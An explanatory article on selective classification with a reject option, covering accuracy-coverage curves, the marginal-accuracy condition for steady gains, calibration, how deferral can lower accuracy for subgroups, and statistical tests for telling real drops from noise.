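# Deferring Uncertain Predictions: Does Accuracy on the Rest Improve Steadily, and When Does It Fail to for a Subgroup?

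## What does it mean to defer uncertain predictions, and which way should accuracy move?

A machine-learning model normally returns an answer for every case, even when that answer is little better than a guess. With deferral, the model still predicts every case but also produces a number for how uncertain each prediction is, and only the less uncertain predictions are used. The other cases go to a person or a further test, or get no answer. A screening programme for eye disease might use the model's less uncertain grades and send the remaining photographs to a doctor.

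Deferral improves accuracy only if wrong predictions are more common among the uncertain cases. If they are, deferring some of those cases raises accuracy on the rest, and deferring more should raise it further. This pattern often holds for a test set as a whole, but it can fail over part of the range of deferral rates, or for one group of patients or users even when average accuracy rises as expected.

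### The reject option

The idea is much older than today's neural networks. C. K. Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, considered a machine for reading numerals printed in magnetic ink on checks and other business documents. Worn printing and electrical noise could make a signal resemble more than one character, so Chow let the machine reject a signal instead of naming a character. Chow treated a misreading as worse than a rejection, and a rejection as worse than a correct reading. One of Chow's design goals was to make the fewest errors for a given rejection rate.

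Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, restated the rule in terms of a threshold. The machine calculates the probability of each character given the signal, takes the largest, and rejects the signal if that probability is below 1 − t. Here t is the penalty for a rejection, on a scale where the penalty is 0 for a correct reading and 1 for an error. If the penalty for a rejection is a fifth of the penalty for an error, t is 0.2, and the machine rejects any signal whose most probable character has a probability under 80%. Chow also pointed out that the machine would have read some of the rejected signals correctly.

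El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, used the name "selective classification" for the same practice, and Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied it to deep learning. Others call it abstention, referral or rejection. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, describe all such systems as a predictor combined with a rejector, which determines whether the system outputs the prediction.

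### Coverage and retained accuracy

A system ranks its predictions by an *uncertainty score*, and *confidence* is the same ranking reversed. The system keeps predictions whose uncertainty is below a *threshold* and defers the rest. In an example from a Stanford AI Lab explainer, a model classifies a chest X-ray as negative for pleural effusion (excess fluid around the lungs) with a confidence of 0.7. The system defers this prediction if the confidence threshold is 0.8, but returns "negative" if the threshold is 0.6.

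The *deferral rate* is the share of cases that the system defers, and *coverage* is the share that it keeps, so the two add up to one. *Retained accuracy* is accuracy on the kept cases alone. Much of the literature works with its complement, *selective risk*. Write g(x) = 1 if the system keeps case x and g(x) = 0 if it defers it. Then, following El-Yaniv and Wiener:

- coverage = E[g(x)]
- selective risk = E[loss × g(x)] / coverage

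If the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, retained accuracy is one minus selective risk. The same two quantities apply to language models, as in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026). A *threshold sweep* computes retained accuracy at every cut-off, or at a grid of them, and plotting the results against coverage gives the *accuracy-coverage curve*. These measures exclude the outcomes of deferred cases, so they differ from the combined accuracy of model and person.

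Chow's error rate differs from selective risk because it divides the number of errors by all cases, including the rejected ones. Rejecting a case can remove an error but never add one, so the rate cannot rise as the machine rejects more. Retained accuracy is calculated over only the kept cases, so deferring a correct prediction lowers it.

### The direction of the curve

As a system defers more of its uncertain predictions, its accuracy on the predictions it keeps should rise. People often state this backwards, saying that accuracy should rise as they include more uncertain predictions. That pattern would be a sign of a harmful uncertainty score, one that ranks wrong predictions as more certain than right ones.

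Part of the confusion comes from how researchers draw the curve. If accuracy improves as more cases are deferred, a plot with coverage on the horizontal axis slopes downward from left to right, which is why the Stanford AI Lab's explainer describes its plots from right to left. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models' errors can be predicted, puts the rejection rate on that axis instead, so the same improvement makes the curve slope upward. Thresholds also differ in direction, since raising the minimum confidence defers more cases, while raising the maximum tolerated uncertainty defers fewer.

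Accuracy is undefined at the end of the curve where the system defers every prediction. *PredictaBoard* sets it to 100% there, while Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, set it to zero. Both values are conventions, so a curve that reaches 100% only at that point is not evidence that deferring helps.

*Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) gives the usual reason for expecting accuracy to rise steadily: errors are more common among highly uncertain predictions, so discarding those should raise accuracy each time. To test this reasoning, suppose a model makes ten predictions that, from most to least confident, are right, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong, wrong. The system defers the least confident prediction first and works up the list.

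| Cases kept | Correct among them | Retained accuracy | Retained accuracy in a perfect order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 60% | 60% |
| 9 | 6 | 67% | 67% |
| 8 | 6 | 75% | 75% |
| 7 | 5 | 71% | 86% |
| 6 | 5 | 83% | 100% |
| 5 | 4 | 80% | 100% |
| 4 | 3 | 75% | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

Retained accuracy rises overall, from 60% with all ten cases to 83% with six and 100% with three, but it is only 75% with four. It drops at three steps (from eight cases to seven, from six to five, and from five to four), each time because the deferred case was one the model had right. A stretch of the curve where deferring more lowers retained accuracy is a *monotonicity violation*. A flat stretch is a separate finding, *no gain*. Chow's error rate on the same list falls from 40% to zero without ever rising, so it would not show any of the three drops.

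The last column uses the upper bound that Rabanser and Papernot take as their benchmark, in which every correct prediction ranks above every wrong one. If the model's accuracy on all cases is a, this ranking gives 100% accuracy at any coverage up to a, and a divided by coverage beyond that. The bound assumes that all errors are avoidable in principle, so no score can be expected to reach it when the correct label is partly a matter of chance.

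### Where the score comes from

The simplest confidence score is the *top class probability*. A neural network that sorts images into classes usually ends in a softmax layer, which turns its raw outputs into positive numbers that sum to one, and the largest of these serves as the confidence. *Predictive entropy*, −Σ p log p summed over the classes, uses all the probabilities. Higher entropy means lower confidence, and entropy is highest when the probabilities are equal. The two scores rank cases by confidence in the same order when there are two classes, but they can disagree when there are three. For example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 rank as more confident than 0.5, 0.5 and 0 by top probability, but less confident by entropy (0.95 against 0.69).

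Other scores measure how much the answer changes when the model changes. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single setting, so it gives a spread of predictions for each case. Calculating this spread exactly is rarely practical for large networks, but *Monte Carlo dropout* approximates it with less computation. Dropout is a common training technique that randomly switches off units. Here the operator leaves it on at prediction time, runs the same case many times and measures how much the outputs vary. A *deep ensemble* instead uses several networks trained from different starting points.

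Deferral depends only on how confidence values rank the cases. Geifman and El-Yaniv argue that softmax outputs, which other researchers had criticised as poor probabilities, can still rank cases well. Subtracting 0.1 from every confidence value might make an overconfident model better calibrated, but it would not change the ranking and therefore would not change the accuracy-coverage curve.

These scores respond to different sources of uncertainty. *Data uncertainty* (aleatoric uncertainty) is randomness that more data would not remove, as when two diseases look identical on a scan. *Model uncertainty* (epistemic uncertainty) comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data or a better model can reduce it. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) adds that the line between the two depends on the type of model, because a richer model may be able to explain what another treats as noise.

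Hendrickx and colleagues offer a second division, based on the reason for rejecting a prediction. *Ambiguity rejection* covers regions where the model cannot recover the right answer, either because the classes overlap or because the model has the wrong form. *Novelty rejection* covers cases unlike anything in the training data. This division does not match the first exactly, since a model of the wrong form falls under ambiguity although its errors are in principle reducible. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) criticises the field for failing to distinguish clearly between a model's predictions and the process that generated the data, and for drawing misleading links between uncertainty and accuracy. A score's label is therefore weak evidence about its curve, which has to be measured.

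### Retinal images and the random baseline

Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) ran an early large-scale test of deferral on medical images in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*. They trained networks to detect diabetic retinopathy, a leading cause of blindness in working-age adults, on 35,126 photographs from a public competition and tested them on another 53,576. Clinicians had graded the images on five levels, which the researchers reduced to healthy or diseased. For each test image, they drew repeated predictions with Monte Carlo dropout, using the mean for the diagnosis and the standard deviation as the uncertainty score. They then referred the most uncertain images and computed accuracy on the rest.

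Accuracy was at least 90% on the 80% of images retained, compared with about 87% when the researchers instead referred 20% at random. The 95% confidence intervals of the two curves stopped overlapping before 2% of images had been referred, and Leibig and colleagues describe the increase in accuracy as monotonic. These rounded figures imply that at least about a quarter of the referred diagnoses were wrong, roughly double the error rate in the full set. The other referred images would have been diagnosed correctly, which is the loss that Chow had described.

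Referral also changed the mix of images. When the task was to separate healthy eyes from those with any disease, the most uncertain images were mostly of healthy and mildly diseased eyes, the two levels on either side of the dividing line. Images from patients with one healthy and one diseased eye were also more common among referrals. At one threshold, they made up nearly 20% of referred images and about 8% of retained ones. So the uncertainty score picked up cases that a physician would also find unclear. It was worse at detecting images that were not of retinas. The networks were more uncertain on average about everyday photographs, but they were also uncertain enough about real retinas that the score did not separate the two well.

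Random referral is the right comparison because it shows what happens when the score carries no information. Suppose a model is right on a share *a* of all cases, and cases are deferred at random. Each case is equally likely to be kept, whether or not the model is right about it, so expected retained accuracy is *a* at every coverage. The curve is a flat line, at 60% in the ten-case list.

However, accuracy under a single random ordering can be far from the line. Keeping three of the ten cases at random gives a one-in-six chance that all three are right, matching the result from the model's own ranking. A smooth baseline needs many random draws or the exact average. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) averages 1,000 random orderings.

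Some current studies build the baseline into a single figure, the *prediction rejection ratio*. It is the area under the score's curve minus the area for random rejection, divided by the gap between the areas for a perfect order and random rejection. *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026) uses it for software that turns sentences into graphs of their meaning, and *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) uses it for answers from language models. A value of 1 means a perfect order, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. For the ten-case list, averaging each curve over all ten rows gives 81% for the model's order, 89% for the perfect order and 60% for random rejection. The ratio is therefore about 0.74, which is fairly high even though the model's curve drops three times.

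Leibig and colleagues also tried a familiar score, the entropy of the ordinary softmax output with dropout off. For detecting mild disease, it did worse than random referral until they had referred about 30% of the images. They measured the area under the ROC curve (how reliably the model gives a diseased image a higher probability than a healthy one), so the result does not directly apply to retained accuracy. Geifman and El-Yaniv found the opposite ranking of methods on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. At 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% with top class probability and more than 20% with Monte Carlo dropout. They applied dropout only in the last fully connected layer, whereas the retinal networks had it after every convolutional layer. This difference may explain some of the disagreement, but neither study tested it.

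## What has to be true for accuracy to improve at every step?

Deferring a few more cases raises accuracy on the rest if the system's predictions for those cases are less accurate than its average over all the cases it currently keeps. If they are more accurate than that average, deferring them lowers accuracy on the rest.

### The marginal-accuracy rule

Let A(c) be retained accuracy at coverage c, and let a(c) be *marginal accuracy*, the accuracy of the cases lying right at the threshold. Correct predictions that the system keeps make up a share c × A(c) of all cases. A small increase in coverage adds cases that are right at the rate a(c), so this share grows at that rate:

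- d/dc [c × A(c)] = a(c)

By the product rule, the left side equals A(c) + c × dA/dc. Rearranging gives the slope of the accuracy-coverage curve:

- dA/dc = (a(c) − A(c)) / c

Deferring more cases lowers coverage, so it raises retained accuracy where a(c) is below A(c), lowers it where a(c) is above A(c), and leaves it unchanged where the two are equal. Because the slope of the curve is the gap between a(c) and A(c) divided by c, the same gap makes the curve five times as steep at 20% coverage as at full coverage.

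For a finite list, suppose a system keeps n cases with accuracy A and then defers m of them, whose accuracy is b. Retained accuracy changes by m(A − b)/(n − m). In the ten-case list, when the system goes from eight cases to seven, it defers one correct prediction, so A is 75% and b is 100%. The change is (75 − 100)/7, or −3.6 percentage points, which lowers retained accuracy to the 71% in the table.

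When m is 1, b can only be 0% or 100%, so only a perfect order would produce a curve that never drops. In the theory, a(c) is instead the probability that a prediction at that level of uncertainty is right, across the whole population.

### An imperfect ranking can still give a steady curve

The simplest way to satisfy the rule is for accuracy to fall steadily as uncertainty rises. Every case the system keeps is then at least as likely to be right as the cases at the threshold, so the average accuracy of the kept cases cannot be lower than the accuracy at the threshold. A steady fall is sufficient but not necessary, because the rule compares the threshold cases with the average of all the kept cases, not with their immediate neighbours.

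Suppose four equally large blocks of cases are, from most to least confident, 95%, 70%, 80% and 50% accurate. The confidence score misranks the two middle blocks, but retained accuracy still rises with each deferral, from 73.8% with all four blocks to 81.7% with three, 82.5% with two and 95% with one. Deferring the third block raises accuracy because that block is less accurate than the top two combined, even though it is more accurate than the second. If the third block were 90% accurate, deferring it would lower retained accuracy from 85% to 82.5%.

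*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) proves that, in general, retained accuracy never falls as the confidence threshold rises if and only if no band of confidence values is more accurate than the cases above it taken together. Doku calls a band that breaks this condition an inversion zone. The proof rests on retained accuracy at a low threshold being a weighted average of retained accuracy at a higher threshold and the accuracy of the band in between. Raising the threshold therefore lowers retained accuracy only if that band is more accurate than the cases above it. Doku also proves that a correct ranking guarantees the condition but isn't necessary for it, using a counterexample in which the misranked cases have probability zero. The four blocks are a stronger counterexample, because half of all cases are in the wrong order and the curve still rises throughout.

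The distinction matters in practice because Doku recommends dividing confidence into bins and looking for inversions. In advertising data from the company Criteo, tiers based on a hand-tuned score had a conversion rate of 9.31% at low confidence and 6.92% at medium confidence, which Doku counts as an inversion zone. Those two figures show only that the score misranked the tiers. Whether deferring the low tier would have lowered the overall rate also depends on the high tier's rate and size. With a logistic regression on the same features, the rate rose from 4.79% in the low tier to 7.56% in the medium tier and 14.48% in the high tier.

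### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score is *calibrated* if it matches observed accuracy, so that predictions with a confidence of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. If a score is calibrated on a population, the accuracy curve for that population never drops as the threshold rises. Marginal accuracy, which is the accuracy of predictions right at the threshold, equals the threshold, and every prediction above it is at least that likely to be right. Deferring the predictions at the threshold therefore can't lower accuracy on the rest.

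The early theory of the reject option worked with this ideal case. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, considered two classes and a system that knows the true probability w that its best guess is right. If f(w) is the density of w and the system rejects every case with w below t, then:

- share of cases rejected: R(t) = ∫ f(w) dw, from ½ to t
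- errors as a share of all cases: E(t) = ∫ (1 − w) f(w) dw, from t to 1

As t rises, the share of rejected cases grows at the rate f(t) and the share of errors shrinks at the rate (1 − t) f(t), so each extra rejected case removes 1 − t errors on average. Chow found the general form of this relation, which gives the error rate directly from the rejection rates. Retained accuracy is 1 − E(t)/(1 − R(t)). This is the average of w above the threshold, so it cannot fall as t rises.

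However, calibration does not guarantee any gain. A model that is right 60% of the time and assigns a confidence of 0.6 to every case is perfectly calibrated, but its scores cannot separate correct predictions from wrong ones. A model can also be badly overconfident and still rank its predictions perfectly. This happens if, for example, 40% of its predictions are wrong and it assigns 0.99 to every correct prediction and 0.98 to every wrong one.

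Recalibrating a model after training therefore often does little for deferral, because the curve changes only if the order of the scores changes. The most common method, *temperature scaling*, divides a network's raw outputs by a constant before the softmax. This can change the order of the cases only when there are three or more classes. For instance, raw outputs of 1, 0 and −10 give a top probability of 0.73, and outputs of 1.8, 0 and 0 give 0.75. After division by two, the top probabilities are 0.62 and 0.55, so the first case now ranks higher.

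Such changes in order seem to have little effect. Rabanser and Papernot tested three networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Temperature scaling improved calibration in all three, but barely changed the distance between the actual curve and the curve a perfect ranking would produce. Deep ensembles reduced that distance the most, because averaging several networks reorders the cases.

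### Calibration within a subgroup

A score can be calibrated for a population but miscalibrated for a subgroup. Suppose 90% of people belong to a majority group and 10% to a minority group, and the model assigns a confidence of 0.6 to half of the cases in each group and 0.9 to the other half.

| Confidence | Accuracy, everyone | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 95% | 45% |
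| 0.6 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| All cases | 75% | 77.5% | 52.5% |

Deferring the less confident half raises accuracy from 75% to 90% overall, but lowers it from 52.5% to 45% for the minority. A calibration check on the pooled data would not reveal this drop, because the score is perfectly calibrated for everyone taken together.

Shah, Bu and colleagues (2021), in *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria*, constructed an example in which the model predicts a number and the loss is squared error. The marginal rule still applies, since it holds for any average. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, vary evenly between 0 and 1, and the target is their sum plus noise. For the majority, again 90% of people, the variance of the noise is 0.1x₁ + 0.15x₂. For the minority it is 0.1x₁ + 0.15(1 − x₂), so the noise shrinks as x₂ grows. The uncertainty score is the variance for both groups combined, 0.1x₁ + 0.12x₂ +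 0.015.

This score is correct for a random person with given inputs, but it rises with x₂, so the system defers many of the minority cases it predicts best. The minority's mean squared error is 0.125 with no deferral and climbs towards 0.15 as coverage approaches zero, while the majority's falls from 0.125 towards zero. Shah and colleagues also tried a score that used x₁ alone. Error then fell in both groups as the system deferred more cases, but overall error was slightly higher than with the first score.

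In theory, the remedy is calibration within each group. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Selective Classification Via Sufficiency*, proved that if a two-class score is calibrated in every group, raising the threshold improves accuracy in every group. As with the whole population, this is because each group's marginal accuracy equals the threshold. The theorem also covers precision, the share of positive predictions that are right. Shah and colleagues proved a similar result for regression if the predicted mean and variance are both correct within each subgroup.

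One way to look for such failures is to train a second model to predict the first model's mistakes. Rabanser and Papernot draw on a result by Gollakota and colleagues that connects these predictions to *multicalibration*, meaning calibration across many subgroups at once. If the second model predicts the mistakes better than the first model's own confidence does, then the confidence score does not match accuracy for some part of the data.

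Groups can still differ in accuracy when scores are calibrated within each group. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* shows that even when a score equals the true probability in each group, using a single threshold for yes-or-no decisions generally leaves the groups with different rates of correct positive decisions. The same reasoning applies to deferral. At a common threshold of 0.7, one group's kept cases might mostly have a confidence of 0.95 and another's 0.75, so the first group would have higher retained accuracy.

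### The margin distribution

Few models are calibrated within every subgroup. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) study what happens without calibration. They use the *margin*, which is the model's confidence, counted as positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. For two classes, they measure confidence as ½ log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the model gives its predicted class. Confidence is therefore zero when p is 50% and has no upper limit.

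A threshold of τ defers every case with a margin between −τ and τ. The correct predictions that remain have margins of at least τ, and the wrong ones have margins of −τ or less. If F(m) is the share of cases with a margin of at most m, then retained accuracy is:

- A(τ) = (1 − F(τ)) / (F(−τ) + 1 − F(τ))

The distribution of margins therefore determines the whole curve, both for a population and for any subgroup in it. Jones and colleagues derive an exact condition for distributions with a density f. Accuracy rises with τ if, and only if, the following holds at every threshold:

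- f(−τ) / F(−τ) ≥ f(τ) / (1 − F(τ))

The left side is the proportional rate at which raising the threshold slightly removes the remaining errors. The right side is the same rate for correct predictions. For accuracy to rise, the first rate must be at least as high as the second. This is equivalent to the marginal-accuracy rule. Cases at the threshold are right with probability f(τ)/(f(τ) + f(−τ)), and requiring this to be no higher than A(τ) gives the same inequality.

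### When an accuracy of one half decides the direction

The inequality has to hold at every threshold, which is hard to judge from a summary of the data. Jones and colleagues found a simpler test for margins that are symmetric around their mean. It also requires *left-log-concavity*, which means that the logarithm of F is concave to the left of the mean. Moving left from the mean in equal steps, each step must cut off at least as large a proportion of the remaining tail as the step before. Normal and uniform distributions have this property, and so does an equal mixture of two normal distributions of the same width, even if it has two peaks. A distribution with a heavy left tail, in which very confident errors thin out slowly, lacks this property.

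Proposition 1 of Jones and colleagues applies when the margin distribution is symmetric and left-log-concave. Across all thresholds, retained accuracy then rises with τ if accuracy without deferral is above one half, and falls if it is below. At exactly one half, retained accuracy is flat, which the proposition counts as rising.

The proof uses symmetry to rewrite the inequality as a comparison of f/F at two points. If the mean is μ, the tail above τ is a mirror image of the tail below 2μ − τ, so the two points are −τ and 2μ − τ. When accuracy is at least one half, μ is zero or positive, so −τ is the point further to the left, and left-log-concavity makes f/F larger there. When τ is less than μ, the second point lies to the right of the mean, where left-log-concavity does not apply, so the proof instead uses the fact that no more than half of the cases have margins below τ. When accuracy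 is under one half, μ is negative and the comparison reverses.

The formula gives the following accuracies for four distributions. All but the last are symmetric.

| Distribution of margins | τ = 0 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 0.5 | 69% | 76% | 82% | 87% |
| Normal, mean −0.5 | 31% | 24% | 18% | 13% |
| Heavy tails (Student's t, 2 degrees of freedom), mean 0.5 | 67% | 70% | 71% | 70% |
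| Normal centred on 0.75, then skewed left | 57% | 59% | 56% | 45% |

The two normal distributions are mirror images with a standard deviation of 1, and accuracy rises with τ for the first and falls for the second. Overall accuracy can rise even when accuracy falls in one group. If half of the cases come from the second distribution and half from a normal distribution with the same standard deviation and a mean of 2, overall accuracy rises from 64% to 75% between τ = 0 and τ = 1, while accuracy on the cases from the second distribution drops from 31% to 18%. Both results follow from Proposition 1, and Jones and colleagues give a similar example.

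The heavy-tailed distribution is symmetric and its accuracy starts above one half, but it is not left-log-concave. Its accuracy peaks and then drifts back towards 50%, because confident errors become nearly as common as confident correct predictions. By the converse part of Proposition 1, a symmetric distribution must be left-log-concave if accuracy rises with τ for every left or right shift that keeps the starting accuracy at one half or more. Because this condition covers all such shifts, a single rising curve is not evidence of left-log-concavity.

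### Skewed margins

Real margins are often lopsided, so Proposition 2 extends the theory to a family of *skew-symmetric* distributions, which tilt a symmetric shape to one side. If accuracy rises for the symmetric version, it also rises after any tilt to the right, which reduces confident errors relative to confident correct predictions. Similarly, any tilt to the left preserves a fall in accuracy.

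The proposition does not cover cases where accuracy would rise with deferral but the margin distribution is then skewed to the left. Jones and colleagues found this case in two of their datasets, Waterbirds (photographs of birds) and CheXpert-device (chest X-rays). In each dataset, the model was right more than half of the time on the subgroup with the lowest starting accuracy, but that subgroup's margins had negative skewness (−0.30 in Waterbirds and −0.33 in CheXpert-device). Accuracy in both subgroups first rose and then fell as the model deferred more predictions. Jones and colleagues left open which distributions produce such curves.

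The last row of the table reproduces the pattern. It shows the results for a normal distribution, for which accuracy would rise throughout, after it has been tilted left to a skewness of −0.30. Accuracy starts at 57%, rises about two points by the time the system has deferred half the cases, and falls to 45% when only about one case in 20 remains. Any left tilt of a normal distribution makes some decline unavoidable, because the right tail becomes thinner than the left and nearly all the remaining predictions are wrong at high enough thresholds. If the starting accuracy is high, though, the decline may come at a coverage too low to matter. These calculations cover one family of distributions and were not fitted to either dataset.

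The tilted normal example also shows that the one-half rule requires symmetry. The distribution is left-log-concave, but accuracy starts above one half and still turns down. The Stanford AI Lab explainer and the summary in *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency* omit the symmetry condition and apply the rule to left-log-concave margins in general.

Accuracy can also rise when the rule predicts that it will fall. Doku tested a model that assigned 10,000 hospital stays to one of 12 care pathways. Its overall accuracy was only 34.8%, but accuracy on the retained predictions rose at each threshold tested, reaching 64.3% at 23% coverage and 98.6% at 0.9% coverage. If the margins had been symmetric and left-log-concave, accuracy would have fallen. With 12 possible answers, a model can be wrong most of the time while its confidence still helps identify which answers are right, so a starting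 accuracy below one half is a warning sign mainly when there are two classes.

Later theory does not appear to have settled the case of left-skewed margins. Doku's condition applies to any distribution but does not address skew, and like the exact inequality of Jones and colleagues, it must be checked across the whole range of thresholds. For a subgroup with skewed margins, there is still no rule like the one-half rule to predict the direction of the accuracy curve from the subgroup's starting accuracy.

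## How does a threshold sweep reveal a violation, and how can it be told from noise?

A threshold sweep needs each test case's uncertainty score, its subgroup, and whether the prediction was right. Computing the accuracy curve from these is simple, but deciding which drops in the curve would appear again in new data is harder.

### The procedure

1. Run the model on labelled cases from outside its training data, and record each uncertainty score and whether the prediction was right.
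2. Sort the cases from least to most uncertain.
3. Treat cases with equal scores as a single block.
4. Choose a grid of coverages, such as 100%, 95%, 90% and so on. At each one, divide the number of correct predictions kept by the number of cases kept.
5. Next to each result, write down how many cases remain and how accurate the model was on the cases deferred since the previous grid point.
6. Repeat the calculation for each subgroup.

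Step 3 matters because the order of tied cases is arbitrary. If a data file lists healthy patients first, a sort that leaves ties in file order can create a rise or drop in accuracy that has nothing to do with the score. It is safest to calculate accuracy only at the edges of a block of tied cases, where the system keeps or defers the whole block. For a coverage inside the block, the analyst can use the expected result under a random order. If 30 of 40 tied predictions are correct, keeping ten of them adds 7.5 correct predictions on average. *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions* (2026) treats ties similarly in a related method, merging tied points and replacing their labels with the average.

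Some scores produce many ties. Rabanser and Papernot advise against histogram binning, a calibration method that gives every score in a range the same value, because the choice among tied cases is then effectively random. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) re-examines an extreme case, a yes-or-no score for whether entropy falls at every step of a language model's reasoning. Of 300 answers, 221 passed, so the curve for this score has only two real points, at 73.7% and 100% coverage, with interpolation between them.

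The grid can run over thresholds instead of coverages. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which studies scientific questions that a model may decline to answer, sweeps the confidence threshold from 0 to 1 and also reports risk at 80% and 90% coverage. If most confidence values are above 0.95, evenly spaced thresholds put most cases into a single step, which could hide a drop in accuracy that evenly spaced coverages would show.

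### Two curves for one subgroup

An analyst can draw a subgroup's curve in two ways. One is to apply a common threshold to everyone and record what happens to the subgroup. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (2026) defines the quantities needed, where S is confidence, t is the threshold and E = 1 marks an error:

- coverage of group g: c_g(t) = P(S ≥ t | G = g)
- selective risk of group g: R_g(t) = P(E = 1 | S ≥ t, G = g)

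The subgroup's retained accuracy, 1 − R_g(t), plotted against the threshold t, shows how a deployed system with one threshold would affect the subgroup. Ranking the subgroup's cases separately and deferring a fixed share of them instead shows how well the score separates right from wrong predictions within the subgroup.

The two can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 people in a test set belong to a subgroup. A threshold that keeps 80% of all people might keep only 44% of the subgroup but 84% of everyone else.

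| What the system defers | Subgroup cases kept | Correct among them | Subgroup accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 160 | 80% |
| The most uncertain 20% of the subgroup | 160 | 136 | 85% |
| The most uncertain 20% of everyone | 88 | 69 | 78% |

Because both methods use the same score, all three results lie on one curve of subgroup accuracy against subgroup coverage. The common threshold moves the subgroup much further along this curve, so a drop found with one method will also appear with the other, but at a different deferral rate.

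A flat stretch is harder to interpret when the horizontal axis shows overall coverage. The score may not separate the subgroup's correct predictions from its errors, or the system may not have deferred anyone from the subgroup there. Reporting the subgroup's coverage at each point distinguishes the two cases.

### Why small samples mislead

If accuracy is p on n cases, its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a subgroup of 200 cases with 80% accuracy, the standard error is about 3 percentage points at full coverage and about 9 points when 20 cases remain. If 16 of those 20 are correct, an exact 95% confidence interval runs from 56% to 94%.

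Drops at the low-coverage end are common even if the score carries no information. If only 20 predictions remain and each has an 80% chance of being right, 15 or fewer will be right 37% of the time, which puts the measured accuracy at least five points below the true accuracy.

A large test set only moves the problem to a lower coverage. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) plots the risk curve of a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 10,000 test images. The classifier made 446 errors, and the four most confident ones account for the first four peaks in the curve, up to a coverage of about 27%. The most confident errors were on ambiguous or mislabeled images. Four errors among about 2,700 images is a risk of only 0.15%, so these peaks are weak evidence that the score ranks cases badly.

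### Comparing two points on the same curve

It is tempting to put a confidence interval around each point and look for overlap. This doesn't work, because the points share most of their cases. Suppose a system keeps n cases, then defers m of them and keeps the other k. If A_n and A_k are the accuracies before and after, and b is the accuracy of the deferred cases, then:

- A_k − A_n = (m/n) × (A_k − b)

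The change in retained accuracy is thus a fixed multiple of the difference in accuracy between the kept and deferred cases. These two sets don't overlap, so an ordinary test for comparing two proportions applies.

For example, suppose a model is right on 320 of 400 cases (80%), and the system defers 100 of the 400, including 90 that the model got right. Accuracy on the remaining 300 is 76.7%, a drop of 3.3 points. The correct way to test this drop is to compare accuracy on the deferred cases (90%) with accuracy on the kept ones (76.7%). The drop then has a standard error of about one point, a third of its size. Comparing 80% with 76.7% as if they were independent would give a standard error of 3.2 points, and the drop would look like noise. Their separate 95% intervals, 76–84% and 72–81%, also overlap heavily. But the two accuracies are not independent, because the 300 kept cases are part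 of the original 400.

A *paired bootstrap* gives a similar answer by simulation. The analyst draws a new test set of the same size from the original cases, with replacement, calculates accuracy at both coverages in that sample, and records the difference. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences forms a 95% interval for the change in accuracy. If several images come from the same patient, the analyst should draw patients instead of images, because errors on one patient's images tend to be correlated.

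Traub and colleagues instead use the bootstrap to compare 13 confidence scores. They draw 500 samples from each test set and apply a significance test across them. That procedure is unsuitable for comparing two coverages, because drawing more samples makes the test more decisive without adding new cases. The bootstrap interval does not have this problem.

### Bins and isotonic regression

A plot of accuracy in *disjoint bins* of uncertainty is a good guide to which two coverages to test, because each case counts in only one bin and the results are close to independent. By the marginal-accuracy rule, the important comparison is between a bin and all the more confident cases combined.

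The choice of bins can change the result. Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues (2022), in *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions*, make this criticism of a standard calibration test and propose a method without bins, based on *isotonic regression*. Here, isotonic regression finds the best-fitting sequence of accuracies that never rises from one block to the next, replacing any out-of-order neighbours with their average. For the earlier blocks with accuracies of 95%, 70%, 80% and 50%, the fit is 95%, 75%, 75% and 50%.

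Dimitriadis and colleagues designed their method for predicted probabilities of an event, but it also works with confidence as the prediction and a correct answer as the event. The null hypothesis is then that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. If so, when cases are ordered by confidence, an upper limit on accuracy for any run of consecutive cases also applies to every less confident case, and a lower limit applies to every more confident one. They calculate both limits for every possible run, with a correction for the number of runs. The hypothesis is rejected if a lower limit is above an upper limit at any confidence level.

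The test rarely raises false alarms, but it needs a lot of data. In one simulation, the true probability of the event rises with the prediction, falls from 64% to 36% (calculated from the simulation's formula), then rises again. The test detected this fall in only 1% of trials with 512 cases, 14% with 1,024 and 81% with 2,048. For a milder curve with a fall of about 8 points, it detected the fall in 16% of trials with 16,384 cases and 89% with 32,768. Passing the test is therefore almost no evidence that a subgroup of a few hundred cases is free of violations.

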